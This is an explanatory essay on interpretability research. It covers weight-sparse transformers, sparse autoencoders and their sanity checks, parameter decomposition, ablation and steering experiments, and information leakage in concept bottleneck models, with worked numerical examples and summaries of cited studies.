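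To test this, the researchers chose a set of simple tasks. For each one, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance, and counted the parts left in the remaining circuit. They did the same with ordinary dense networks that predicted text about equally well. The circuits in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller on average.

A small circuit might be enough for a task without being what the network normally uses, as the duplicate circuits in the previous section showed. The researchers therefore also ran the reverse test, removing only the circuit, and performance dropped sharply. This is better evidence than a small circuit alone because it rules out a second circuit elsewhere that could do the task just as well.

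*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights in a sparse model that writes code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models had individual explanations, far more than in the dense ones. The paper also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable, which is fair but makes the overall share of explained parameters less impressive. If 99 percent of the weights are zero and half of the rest have explanations, 99.5 percent of the parameters count as interpretable, even though half of the non-zero weights remain unexplained.

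The comparison with dense networks is at equal loss, unlike the test Guide Labs ran. It shows that a readable network can predict text as well as a particular dense one, but not how much more compute the readable network needs. There is reason to expect that it needs much more. If only one weight in a hundred is non-zero, a sparse network needs matrices with a hundred times as many entries to have as many working connections as a dense one, and standard hardware spends time multiplying the zeros. The comparison also concerns simple behaviours. A circuit for a simple task may fit on a page, but a large model does so many things that nobody could read a page for each.

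### Two ways to be readable

| | Steerling-8B | Weight-sparse transformers |
|---|---|---|
| What a person can read | How concepts add up in the last step | The connections that carry out a simple task |
| Where the labels come from | A list fixed before training | People who study the network afterwards |
| What stays opaque | Everything before the concept layer, and the residual | Behaviours nobody has traced, and units nobody can name |
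| How researchers tested performance | Scaling curves, and tests against peers with more computing effort | Circuit size at equal loss |
| Likely cost | Small in parameters at 8 billion, unknown in performance | High, because most of each matrix is empty |

Weight-sparse networks come closer than Steerling-8B to being decomposable in Lipton's sense. Steerling-8B explains only one step of its computation, but it does so for any text it writes, and it is large enough to be of some practical use. A hospital could use Steerling-8B today to find out why it wrote a certain sentence, though the hospital might only learn that the concept "cardiology" was active. With a weight-sparse model, someone would first have to find the relevant circuit and work out what its units mean, but would then know much more about how the model reached its output.

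The OpenAI researchers also tried to connect their sparse networks to existing dense ones. They trained a sparse network together with a set of "bridges", linear maps that convert the dense network's representation at each layer into the sparse network's and back. They trained these to keep text prediction accurate when some layers came from one network and some from the other. If this can be made reliable, a person could study a behaviour in the sparse network and check it in the dense one, without giving up the dense network's performance.

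## Reconstruction tests: rewriting a finished network as separate features

Researchers most often use a sparse autoencoder to interpret an ordinary network after training. It rewrites each representation as a sum of a few features, which researchers hope are the ones the network stores in superposition. The rewriting is approximate, so we can measure how much of the original it keeps.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

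A sparse autoencoder takes a representation *x* and computes

*z* = *f*(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

*x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

The top line is the encoder. It gives every feature an activation, and the function *f*, often ReLU, sets most of these to zero. The bottom line is the decoder. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is one feature's direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation. There are typically 16 to 64 times as many features as there are numbers in *x*. In the standard design, training minimises the average of

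‖*x* − *x̂*‖<sup>2</sup> + *λ*(*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub> + … + *z*<sub>m</sub>)

The squared distance penalises errors in the reconstruction, the sum penalises activity, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Several newer designs limit activity in other ways. TopK keeps only the *k* largest activations for each representation. BatchTopK keeps an average of *k* per representation across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

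For example, suppose *x* is (3, 5) and the decoder has three directions: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The table compares three ways to rewrite *x*, with *λ* = 0.1 and no *b* terms.

| Active features | *x̂* | Squared error | Sum of activations | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 3, B at 5 | (3, 5) | 0 | 8 | 0.80 |
| B at 1, C at 5 | (3, 5) | 0 | 6 | 0.60 |
| C at 5.8 | (3.48, 4.64) | 0.36 | 5.8 | 0.94 |

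A with B and B with C both rebuild *x* perfectly, but B with C has the lower loss because it needs less total activation. If we raise *λ* to 2, C alone has the lowest loss (11.96, compared with 12 for B with C and 16 for A with B). The loss doesn't depend on how the original network uses *x*, so it favours a description that mixes A and B even if the network treats them as separate features. More data may not help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that learns only from reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

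### What a small error can hide

The usual measure of reconstruction is the variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖<sup>2</sup>) / (average of ‖*x* − mean of *x*‖<sup>2</sup>)

A score of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than always giving the average representation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. With about 160 features active at a time, a JumpReLU autoencoder scored 0.85, leaving 15 percent of the variance unexplained.

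That 15 percent could be noise, or it could contain something important. Suppose a layer has a total variance of 100, and one feature has an activation of 10 on one token in 10,000 and 0 on the rest. The feature contributes about 10<sup>2</sup>/10,000 = 0.01 to the variance. An autoencoder that misses it completely explains only 0.01 percentage points less of the variance, which nobody would notice, even if the feature marked requests for help with a crime.

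A better test is to put *x̂* back into the network in place of *x*, let the remaining layers run, and measure how much worse the network predicts text. Researchers often compare this rise in loss with the rise they get by replacing *x* with zeros. Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally, 2.4 with the reconstruction and 10 with zeros. The reconstruction raises the loss by 5 percent as much as zeros do, which researchers would usually report as 95 percent of the loss recovered. This score is high mainly because zeros raise the loss so much. A rise of 0.4 still means that the network typically gives the correct token a third less probability.

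We can also measure a reconstruction by how much training compute a model would need to reach the same loss. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* cites a result in which researchers replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million features. The altered model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after 10 percent of its training compute. Models improve slowly late in training, so even a small rise in loss can cancel the gains from most of the compute.

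All of these measures are averages over ordinary text, so rare features still have little effect on them. Researchers can test directly whether a reconstruction keeps a particular kind of information. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in 2025 with linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation. They trained some probes to recognise harmful requests from Gemma's original representations and others from the reconstructions alone. The probes trained on reconstructions did significantly worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, so the part that the reconstructions left out contained information about harmful intent.

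### Planted features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial representations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as the features and built each representation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. Then they trained four kinds of autoencoder, giving each one the correct number of features and the correct number of active ones. To check whether an autoencoder had recovered a feature, they looked for a decoder direction close to it, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

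When every planted feature was equally common, three of the designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which organises its features in a hierarchy) explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK had a direction with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs then explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the planted features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them very common. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8 percent of features produce about 55 percent of all activations. An autoencoder can therefore explain much of the variance while missing most of the features.

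Korznikov and colleagues argue that real networks would be even harder, because their features are correlated and the planted ones were not. This isn't certain, because the artificial data was also unusually crowded, with about 20 active features sharing 100 dimensions at any time. In Gemma, the autoencoder used 160 active features for 2,304 dimensions, about a third as many per dimension. But crowding can't explain every failure, since TopK found nearly all the equally common features in the same 100 dimensions. The experiment shows that variance explained is a poor guide to whether an autoencoder has found the right features, but it doesn't measure what share of a real model's features an autoencoder finds.

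### Random parts and random networks

If an autoencoder succeeds by learning a network's features, it should do much worse when part of it can't learn. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Gemma with three autoencoders whose learning was restricted. The first kept its decoder directions at their random starting values, so it could learn when to use each direction but couldn't change the directions themselves. The second kept its encoder random, so it could learn the directions but not which inputs should activate each feature. In the third, which they call soft-frozen, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

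| JumpReLU autoencoder | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 |
| Random encoder | 0.60 |
| Random decoder | 0.58 |

Other tests distinguished the versions less clearly. In one, a classifier had to recognise a concept, such as the topic of a news story, from the single feature that tracked it best. A BatchTopK autoencoder with a random decoder scored 0.70, as did the fully trained one. One with a random encoder scored 0.65, and guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues explain that an autoencoder with tens of thousands of features will have some that match a concept by chance. Soft-frozen autoencoders also came close to fully trained ones in automated scores for feature labels and in a test of editing the model's answers.

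The reconstruction results don't fully support the conclusion by Korznikov and colleagues that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders. The two versions with random parts explained far less variance than the fully trained one. The soft-frozen version came close, but it was hardly random, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to some learned feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen results show that autoencoders need to move their directions only part of the way toward learned features. The single-feature classifiers are stronger evidence against the usual tests, because completely random directions did as well as learned ones.

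Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance. A network like this can't predict text. They trained autoencoders on it in the usual way and used a language model to describe what activated each feature. In many cases, both the descriptions and the reconstructions scored about as well as those from the trained model, especially for the larger models.

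In a further control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the readable features of a random network come from the text. Normally, the word "lion" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, and random layers preserve enough of this pattern for an autoencoder to find it. Consistent with this, most features in the random networks responded to just one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in the trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

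Heap and colleagues themselves raise a possible defence of the autoencoders, which is that the features they found in the random network were real. A random network does carry information about which word it received, and "the word lion" may be an accurate label for one of its features. But if so, an accurate label isn't evidence that a feature came from training, let alone that it plays a part in the model's reasoning. To show that features came from training, researchers need to compare the trained network with a random one and look for features, like those in the later layers, that only the trained network has.

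### Different features from different seeds

The random seed determines an autoencoder's initial weights. If a network had one true set of features and autoencoders could find it, the seed shouldn't affect which features they learn. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, varying only the seed.

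The features of two autoencoders come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

On one layer of Pythia 160M, autoencoders trained with different random seeds shared 42 percent of their features, with about 33,000 features per autoencoder. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per autoencoder, they shared only 30 percent. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine seeds on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of an autoencoder's features had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had good descriptions, although shared features scored better on average.

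One explanation is that the network has more features than an autoencoder can hold, so each run finds a different sample. Larger autoencoders should then agree more, but they agreed less. Another explanation is that the representation can be divided up in many equally good ways, as in the example with A, B and C. Paulo and Belrose lean towards this view. They treat an autoencoder's features as a useful way to divide the space into categories, which can be divided further, and doubt that these features are a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

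The overlap between seeds was higher with longer training and with the older ReLU design, which penalizes activity. Earlier studies had found overlaps above 90 percent, but with smaller ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2. TopK was less stable across seeds even though it was the best of four designs at finding the planted features, so stability isn't a reliable guide to whether a design finds the right features.

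### Splitting and absorption

Larger autoencoders often replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured this in published autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, using a simple property, the first letter of a word. It trained a classifier to recognise the letter from the best single feature, then from the best two, and concluded that the property had split if the second feature made the classifier much more accurate. This happened for L but not for N.

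Unlike splitting, which makes a list of features longer, absorption can make the list misleading. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for words that begin with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active when "lion" appears. But the autoencoder can activate fewer features by building the L direction into the "lion" feature and leaving the L feature off. Someone who inspects the L feature would see it respond to "lamp" and "letter" and might call it a reliable detector of initial Ls, even though it stays off for "lion".

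The penalty on activity encourages absorption, just as it favoured B with C over A with B. *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in autoencoders that were larger or had fewer active features. So both of these changes can make individual features less reliable, even though they seem the most likely to give cleaner features.

### Practical tasks

An imperfect list of features could still be useful. Smith and colleagues tested this on a practical task, recognising when a user is asking for help with something harmful. They expected autoencoders to have an advantage when the prompts changed, because a classifier using only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data than one using the whole representation.

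The training set had about 4,000 prompts, and the test set had another 3,850 from different sources. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply, and the test set used jailbreaks absent from the training set. Other prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to put a harmful sentence in capitals.

Ordinary linear probes on the original representations were almost perfect, even on the new prompts. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training data. About 20 together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders on conversations, to suit them better to the task, closed only about half the gap.

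The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as how often they ended with brackets. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before the comparison, which may have made the linear probes look better, since the probes could no longer learn to rely on formatting. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods without autoencoders could also detect accidental patterns and poor data.

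Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority, but they still recommend the method for exploring strange behaviour when nobody knows what to look for. Linear probes can't replace it there, because a probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect. They also argue that researchers don't always need a model's true features, and that a decent approximation might be enough to debug a failure or recognise deception. This defence is reasonable, but accepting an approximation means giving up the claim that a person can read the whole representation one feature at a time.

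Better designs may solve some of these problems. Smith and colleagues considered Matryoshka autoencoders a hopeful sign because they greatly reduced absorption. But when Korznikov and colleagues later tested them on planted features, these autoencoders did about as badly as BatchTopK and JumpReLU, finding a few more features of medium frequency but missing some of the most common ones. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of related research, warns that newer designs reconstruct representations more accurately but that this may be a poor guide to their usefulness.

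### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts, whereas an autoencoder splits up the numbers that pass through the network. The goal is to find parts such that the network needs only a few of them for any given input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition. The method estimated each part's importance from gradients, which describe the effect of very small changes and may not accurately predict the effect of removing a part. Every part was also as large as the whole network, and the user had to guess in advance how many parts an input would need.

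Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced it with a cheaper method. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

*W* ≈ *U*<sub>1</sub>*V*<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> + *U*<sub>2</sub>*V*<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup> + … + *U*<sub>C</sub>*V*<sub>C</sub><sup>T</sup>

Each part measures how much of the direction *V* is present in its input and adds that amount of *U* to the output. For example, if *V* is (0, 1) and the input is (4, 0), the part adds nothing, so removing it doesn't change the output for that input.

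For every part and input, a small network estimates a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each part by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 stays at full strength, while a part with an importance of 0 can end up at any strength. Training has three aims:

- The parts should add up to the original weights.
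- The network should give the same output as before, whatever the random strengths are.
- The importances should be as small as possible.

The random strengths matter because two parts can look unneeded when they are only cancelling each other out. Suppose one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that always removed them together would classify them as unimportant. Removing only one changes the output by 5. With random strengths, the method has to classify both as important.

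Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose parts they thought they knew. One was the network of Elhage and colleagues that stores five features in two dimensions. The method had 20 parts available and used five, one for each feature, with almost exactly the right directions. The result was the same for 40 features in ten dimensions. They then added a layer to the five-feature network that copies its two-dimensional input. The older method failed on this network, but theirs found the five feature parts and two more for the copying layer, the fewest that can copy two dimensions.

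The two copying parts aren't unique, however. The network uses both for nearly every input, so we could rotate them together and they would still add up to the same matrix. This is the same rotation problem that appears in the theory of hidden layers. Parameter decomposition can separate parts that are used at different times, but it gives no basis for choosing among the ways to divide parts that are always used together.

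In another toy network, 50 units learned to compute 100 simple functions. The program split the weights entering the units into 100 parts, one for each function, and found that the weights leaving the units acted as a single block. The older method had split the outgoing weights into about 100 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues believe their answer is right, and give good reasons, but they admit they didn't know the answer beforehand, so the result is weaker evidence than the recovery of the five features. The result also depended on how much the third aim counted, a setting that nobody could check against a known answer in a real model. When the setting was too low, several parts responded to the same function, and when it was too high, the single block broke up.

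### A whole language model, on a small scale

In May 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a paper by researchers including members of the interpretability company Goodfire, applied a successor to the earlier method on a complete language model. The new method, adversarial parameter decomposition, still uses random strengths, but for each input it also searches for the strengths of the supposedly unimportant parts that disturb the output most. Training then tries to make the network withstand them.

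The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition covered about 28 million of them, leaving out the weights that convert tokens to and from the internal representation. It allowed for 38,912 parts, but only about 10,000 mattered on any input, and an average of 205 mattered for each token.

As in Steerling-8B, a leftover term makes the sum exact by definition. Here, the researchers also measured the model without it.

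| What remains of the model | Prediction loss | Training compute that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the leftover term | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Removing the leftover term hardly changes the loss, so the parts cover nearly all of what the decomposed weights do. But someone who studies only the important parts is studying a noticeably weaker model. Its loss is 2.94, and it typically gives the correct token about 20 percent less probability than the original does.

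*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compares these figures favourably with the 10 percent for GPT-4, because the autoencoder replaced only one layer. The comparison is rough, since a tiny model and GPT-4 may lose very different amounts of training compute for the same rise in loss. The researchers also compared their parts with transcoders, relatives of autoencoders that imitate what a layer does to its input. Their method needed fewer active parts for the same accuracy when each method used its usual training goal. This advantage disappeared when both methods used the same goal, although the transcoders then did worse on measures they hadn't been trained on.

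The method avoided feature splitting. When the researchers raised the number of available parts from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed about the same, while transcoders kept adding narrower features. The random and harmful strengths explain why: if the program divided one part into many near-copies and called only one of them important, the others could switch on too and ruin the output. However, a stable number of parts doesn't show that two runs find the same parts.

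The weakest result came from the search for harmful strengths. After 20 search steps, the altered model's predictions had a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original's, where 0 means no difference. After 160 steps the divergence was 25, and the output bore no resemblance to the original. The supposedly unimportant parts can therefore still destroy the output when set to the right combination of strengths. The researchers reply that complete resistance wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but this leaves open how much resistance is enough.

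The 67-million-parameter model is the largest for which the method's developers have published a full decomposition. *SVD and VPD*, a personal blog post by bigsnarfdude (2026) dated one day after the developers' publication, claims to have run the method on a 13-billion-parameter model. Until someone reproduces it, this is weak evidence that the method works at that size. Decomposing larger models will also require a way to group parts that work together across layers. *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* groups parts whose importances rise and fall together, and it recovered the known circuits in artificial models.

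The developers consider their method nearly ready for larger models. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a commenter doubted that transformers are sparse enough for it. The commenter argued that the circuits most worth finding, such as those for planning or deception, might be active on a large share of tokens, leaving few inputs on which the method could remove them. Someone replied in the LessWrong discussion that the method should in theory separate two frequently active circuits, but that it wasn't known whether it could do so in practice.

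## Intervention experiments: whether each part does what its label says

Parts can add up to a layer almost perfectly and still have the wrong labels. To test a label, researchers change the part it describes and see what happens to the output. The test is strict only if they predict the result first, as Guide Labs' agreement condition requires.

### Predicting a change

Suppose a language model is writing a lease and gives the word "tenant" a logit of 4.1. The decomposition attributes 2.4 of this to the concept "legal text" and 1.7 to everything else, so deleting "legal text" should leave 1.7. If the concept belongs to a sum just before the output, as in Steerling-8B, the altered model gives exactly 1.7, because no later part can change in response to the deletion.

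Suppose the 2.4 comes from a part A in the middle of the network, and a later part B computes 0.75 × ReLU(2.4 − *a*), where *a* is A's contribution. B outputs zero as long as *a* is at least 2.4.

| | A | B | Everything else | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.4 | 0 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Prediction for removing A | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Observed after removing A | 0 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| Observed after removing A and B | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

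The predicted drop is 2.4 and the observed drop is 0.6. The decomposition correctly described the intact model, where A did supply 2.4, but it didn't predict the effect of removing A because B made up for most of the loss. If we remove A but hold B at its usual value of 0, the logit drops by 2.4. Researchers call this 2.4 drop the direct effect of A and the 0.6 drop its total effect. Someone who wants to stop a behaviour by deleting A needs to know the total effect.

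A small effect from removing one part of a model is weak evidence that the part does nothing, because other parts may compensate. In their 2022 paper *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found several attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words) that copy the name "Mary" to the end. When they disabled these heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5 percent, because other heads took over the copying. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters and named it the Hydra effect.

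### Ablation, swapping and steering

Ablation shows whether the output depends on a part when the rest of the model is intact. It provides much weaker evidence of what the part represents. If removing a part makes the model worse at legal text, the part might represent law, long sentences, or something the model needs for all text.

Swapping a value between two inputs tests more directly what a part represents. Suppose someone claims that a certain direction represents the country in the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is". To test this, they run the model on the France prompt and replace the value along that direction with the value from the Japan prompt. If the label is right, the answer should change from "Paris" to "Tokyo". Merely damaging the model could make "Paris" less likely but would rarely produce "Tokyo", so this test is harder to pass by accident.

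Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the representation while the model writes. It shows that the direction can push the output a certain way, but the model may never use that direction without steering. For example, the output weights for the word "court" are a direction, and adding them to the final representation always raises the logit of "court", even in a model that has no representation of law.

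Guide Labs steers Steerling-8B by adding a concept's vector, scaled to length 1, to every layer from a chosen depth onward. The same strength has a much larger effect for some concepts than for others, so the company sets it separately for each one. If a strength of 1 raises the most affected logit by 0.5 and the target is a rise of 10, the strength is set to 20. The additions pass through several nonlinear layers before reaching the concept layer. The guarantee of an exact match covers only changes made at the concept layer, so successful steering of this kind doesn't test the decomposition.

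When Guide Labs suppressed the concept of academic and commercial publishing by subtracting its direction, the logits of words like "Publisher" and "Penguin" fell, but those of unrelated tokens such as "problem" rose. The company's method therefore subtracts only from the logits of tokens that the concept favours. This should give better text, but it departs from the decomposition, because if a concept contributes −2 to the logit of "problem", removing it should raise that logit by 2.

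### Interventions the model has not been trained for

An intervention can put a model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Suppose a unit *u* is always 5 or 7, and the model computes

score = *u* + 3 × ReLU(4 − *u*)

In normal use the second term is zero, so a higher *u* means a higher score. Setting *u* to zero, the simplest form of ablation, raises the score from 7 to 12. A researcher who saw this would conclude that the unit lowers the score, which is the opposite of what it does on every real input.

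Replacing *u* with its average, 6, avoids the problem here, although *u* never equals 6 either. Using the value of *u* from another real input is safer. Even then, the network can end up with a combination of values that no real input produces, because the rest of the network still has values from the original input.

This is why Guide Labs sets a validity condition. Blanking out input words meets it, because Steerling-8B saw blanks throughout its training. An ordinary language model has never seen a blank, so blanking out one of its input words partly measures how it reacts to unfamiliar input. For concepts, the company says that edits should keep activations within the model's normal range.

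### Information that is present and information that is used

A linear probe shows that a representation contains some information, but not that the model uses it. For example, a layer might have two units, where the first measures how positive a review is and the second is 1 if the subject is plural. A probe can read off the plural with perfect accuracy, but if the model's output is three times the first unit, changing the second has no effect on it.

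In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested whether probes can recover a property that a model doesn't need for its task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as tense was the same in every example and so couldn't help. Probes could still recover the property from the models' representations. Much of the information came from the word embeddings the models started with. In artificial tasks, probes recovered a property well above chance even when it varied randomly with respect to the task.

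The same year, Elazar and colleagues used a method called amnesic probing. They removed whatever a linear probe could use to detect a property and measured how much worse the language model BERT became at predicting words. How easily a probe could detect a property was not correlated with how much removing it worsened BERT's predictions. Guide Labs also cites studies in which probes recovered linguistic information with high accuracy from randomised embeddings, much as autoencoders found readable features in random networks.

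For some purposes, it is enough to know that a model contains information about a concept. For example, the linear probes that recognised harmful requests in Gemma are useful for flagging such requests whether or not Gemma relies on the same information. But to show that the model works through a concept, researchers need to intervene on that concept.

Changing a concept can show that it affects the output, but not whether anything outside the concepts does too. Testing that requires holding the concepts fixed and changing everything else. Barbiero and colleagues require that fixing the concepts fixes the output. If a model calls something an apple because it is small and round, changing the background of the picture should make no difference.

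### Concept leakage

In a concept bottleneck, each variable is trained to predict the concept it is labeled with. But the variable is usually a probability such as 0.93, which can carry more information than a yes or no. This makes concept leakage possible, as when a "sports" variable also carries information about gender.

The clearest demonstration comes from Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They built a bottleneck with two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and used it to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They had removed every four and five from the data, so the true value of both concepts was "no" for every image. A classifier given only those true values could do no better than 50 percent, but theirs reached 69 percent.

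The concept detectors were trained before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so their training did not reward passing along extra information for it. That information came from the probabilities. A detector for fours gives a higher probability to a digit that looks slightly like a four than to one that looks nothing like it, and this reveals roughly where the image lies among all the others. Position along the main axis of variation alone was enough to get 86 percent right on the odd-or-even task.

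In another experiment, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true, and the bottleneck contained only two of them. Those two determine the label when they agree, but half the time they disagree and the label depends on the third. The best possible AUC from the two true concepts is therefore 0.875, which a network trained on them achieved. The bottleneck model scored 0.999. Each of its two variables predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a variable that encoded only its own concept would have scored 0.5.

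Correcting a concept's value can make the model's prediction wrong. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a model that tells cats from dogs using the concepts "fur" and "tail", which both animals have. The model gives cats a slightly higher value for fur and dogs a slightly higher value for tail. Suppose a dog gets 0.90 for fur and 0.95 for tail, and a person correctly changes fur to 1. Fur is now higher than tail, so the model changes its answer from "dog" to "cat".

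Havasi and colleagues measured this on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts. In the table, "soft" models pass on a probability for each concept, and "hard" ones pass on only a yes or no. Concept accuracy is the share of photographs for which the model got all 112 concepts right.

| Model | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, two halves trained separately | 48.1% | 72.8% |
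| Soft, trained jointly, concepts count fully | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, trained jointly, concepts count for 1% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, each concept predicted from the earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The third model was the best of the five at naming the bird, though it got every concept right in only 0.1 percent of pictures. Even a model that is right 94 percent of the time on each concept would get all 112 right in only about one picture in a thousand if its errors were independent. Correcting the concepts is a more informative test. As Havasi and colleagues corrected more concepts, the hard models improved, but soft models whose second half had learned from predicted probabilities got worse and still made mistakes when every concept was correct.

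### Recent measurements of leakage

Leakage doesn't lower a model's accuracy, so finding it takes a separate test. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model whose "young" concept also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model recognise men. The paper's test starts with the concepts least related to the label. It trains one simple classifier on their true values and another on the model's predicted values. If the second does better, the predicted values contain information that the true values don't.

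Other measures use mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied two such measures to four bottleneck designs. Concept-task leakage is how much more information a predicted concept provides about the label than the true concept does. Interconcept leakage is the same comparison between pairs of concepts.

| Design | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
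|---|---|---|
| CBM (the standard design) | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM (a vector for each concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM (adds uncertainty about concepts) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM (predicts the label from the image) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The richer concept representations leaked about twice as much as the standard ones. These figures come from a single training run, so small differences mean little. ECBM's near-perfect score is misleading. Its concepts carry no extra information because, as the paper explains, the model doesn't use them to predict the label. ECBM would fail Barbiero and colleagues' test, since changing the image while keeping the concepts fixed could change its answer.

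The numbers are also estimates. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of their measure depended on the classifier used to compute it. They tested the measure mainly on artificial data, where they could control the leakage.

### Remedies and their cost

One remedy is to use hard concepts, which pass on only a yes or no for each concept. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on artificial data whose concepts had nothing to do with the label. Accuracy fell from a high level to about 50 percent, as it should when the concepts are unrelated to the label. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that hard concepts can still leak information, because a moderate number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can reveal a lot about where an image lies. Hard concepts also can't make up for concepts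 missing from the list.

Mahinpei and colleagues tried adding an unlabelled variable to capture concepts missing from the list. It didn't reliably capture them, and the labelled variables still leaked information. Forcing the variables to be uncorrelated didn't work either, since uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other.

Havasi and colleagues had more success with an unlabelled channel, probably because theirs used yes-or-no variables alongside hard concepts. It recovered the accuracy that soft models had gained through leakage, and corrections still worked. To handle correlated concepts, they predict each concept from the image and the concepts before it, so the model can learn that an animal with scales has no fur (the last row of their table). Training this model took about 5 times as long as training a soft model on the birds and 7 times as long on hospital records, by their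 approximate timings. Adding the unlabelled channel raised the hospital figure to 19 times.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead penalises concept representations for carrying too much information. Accuracy then rose with every group of concepts the researchers corrected. The paper takes this as proof that little leakage remained, but a model can leak heavily and still respond well to corrections.

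Espinosa Zarlenga built such a model in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). He used the bird data with only 22 concepts and gave the model 500 unlabelled variables. During training, he penalised mistakes it made when all 22 concepts were set to their true values. The model named 73.3 percent of birds correctly, compared with 47.6 percent for a model with hardly any leakage, and it improved when he corrected its concepts. He argues that real lists of concepts nearly always have gaps, so banning leakage makes models too inaccurate to use.

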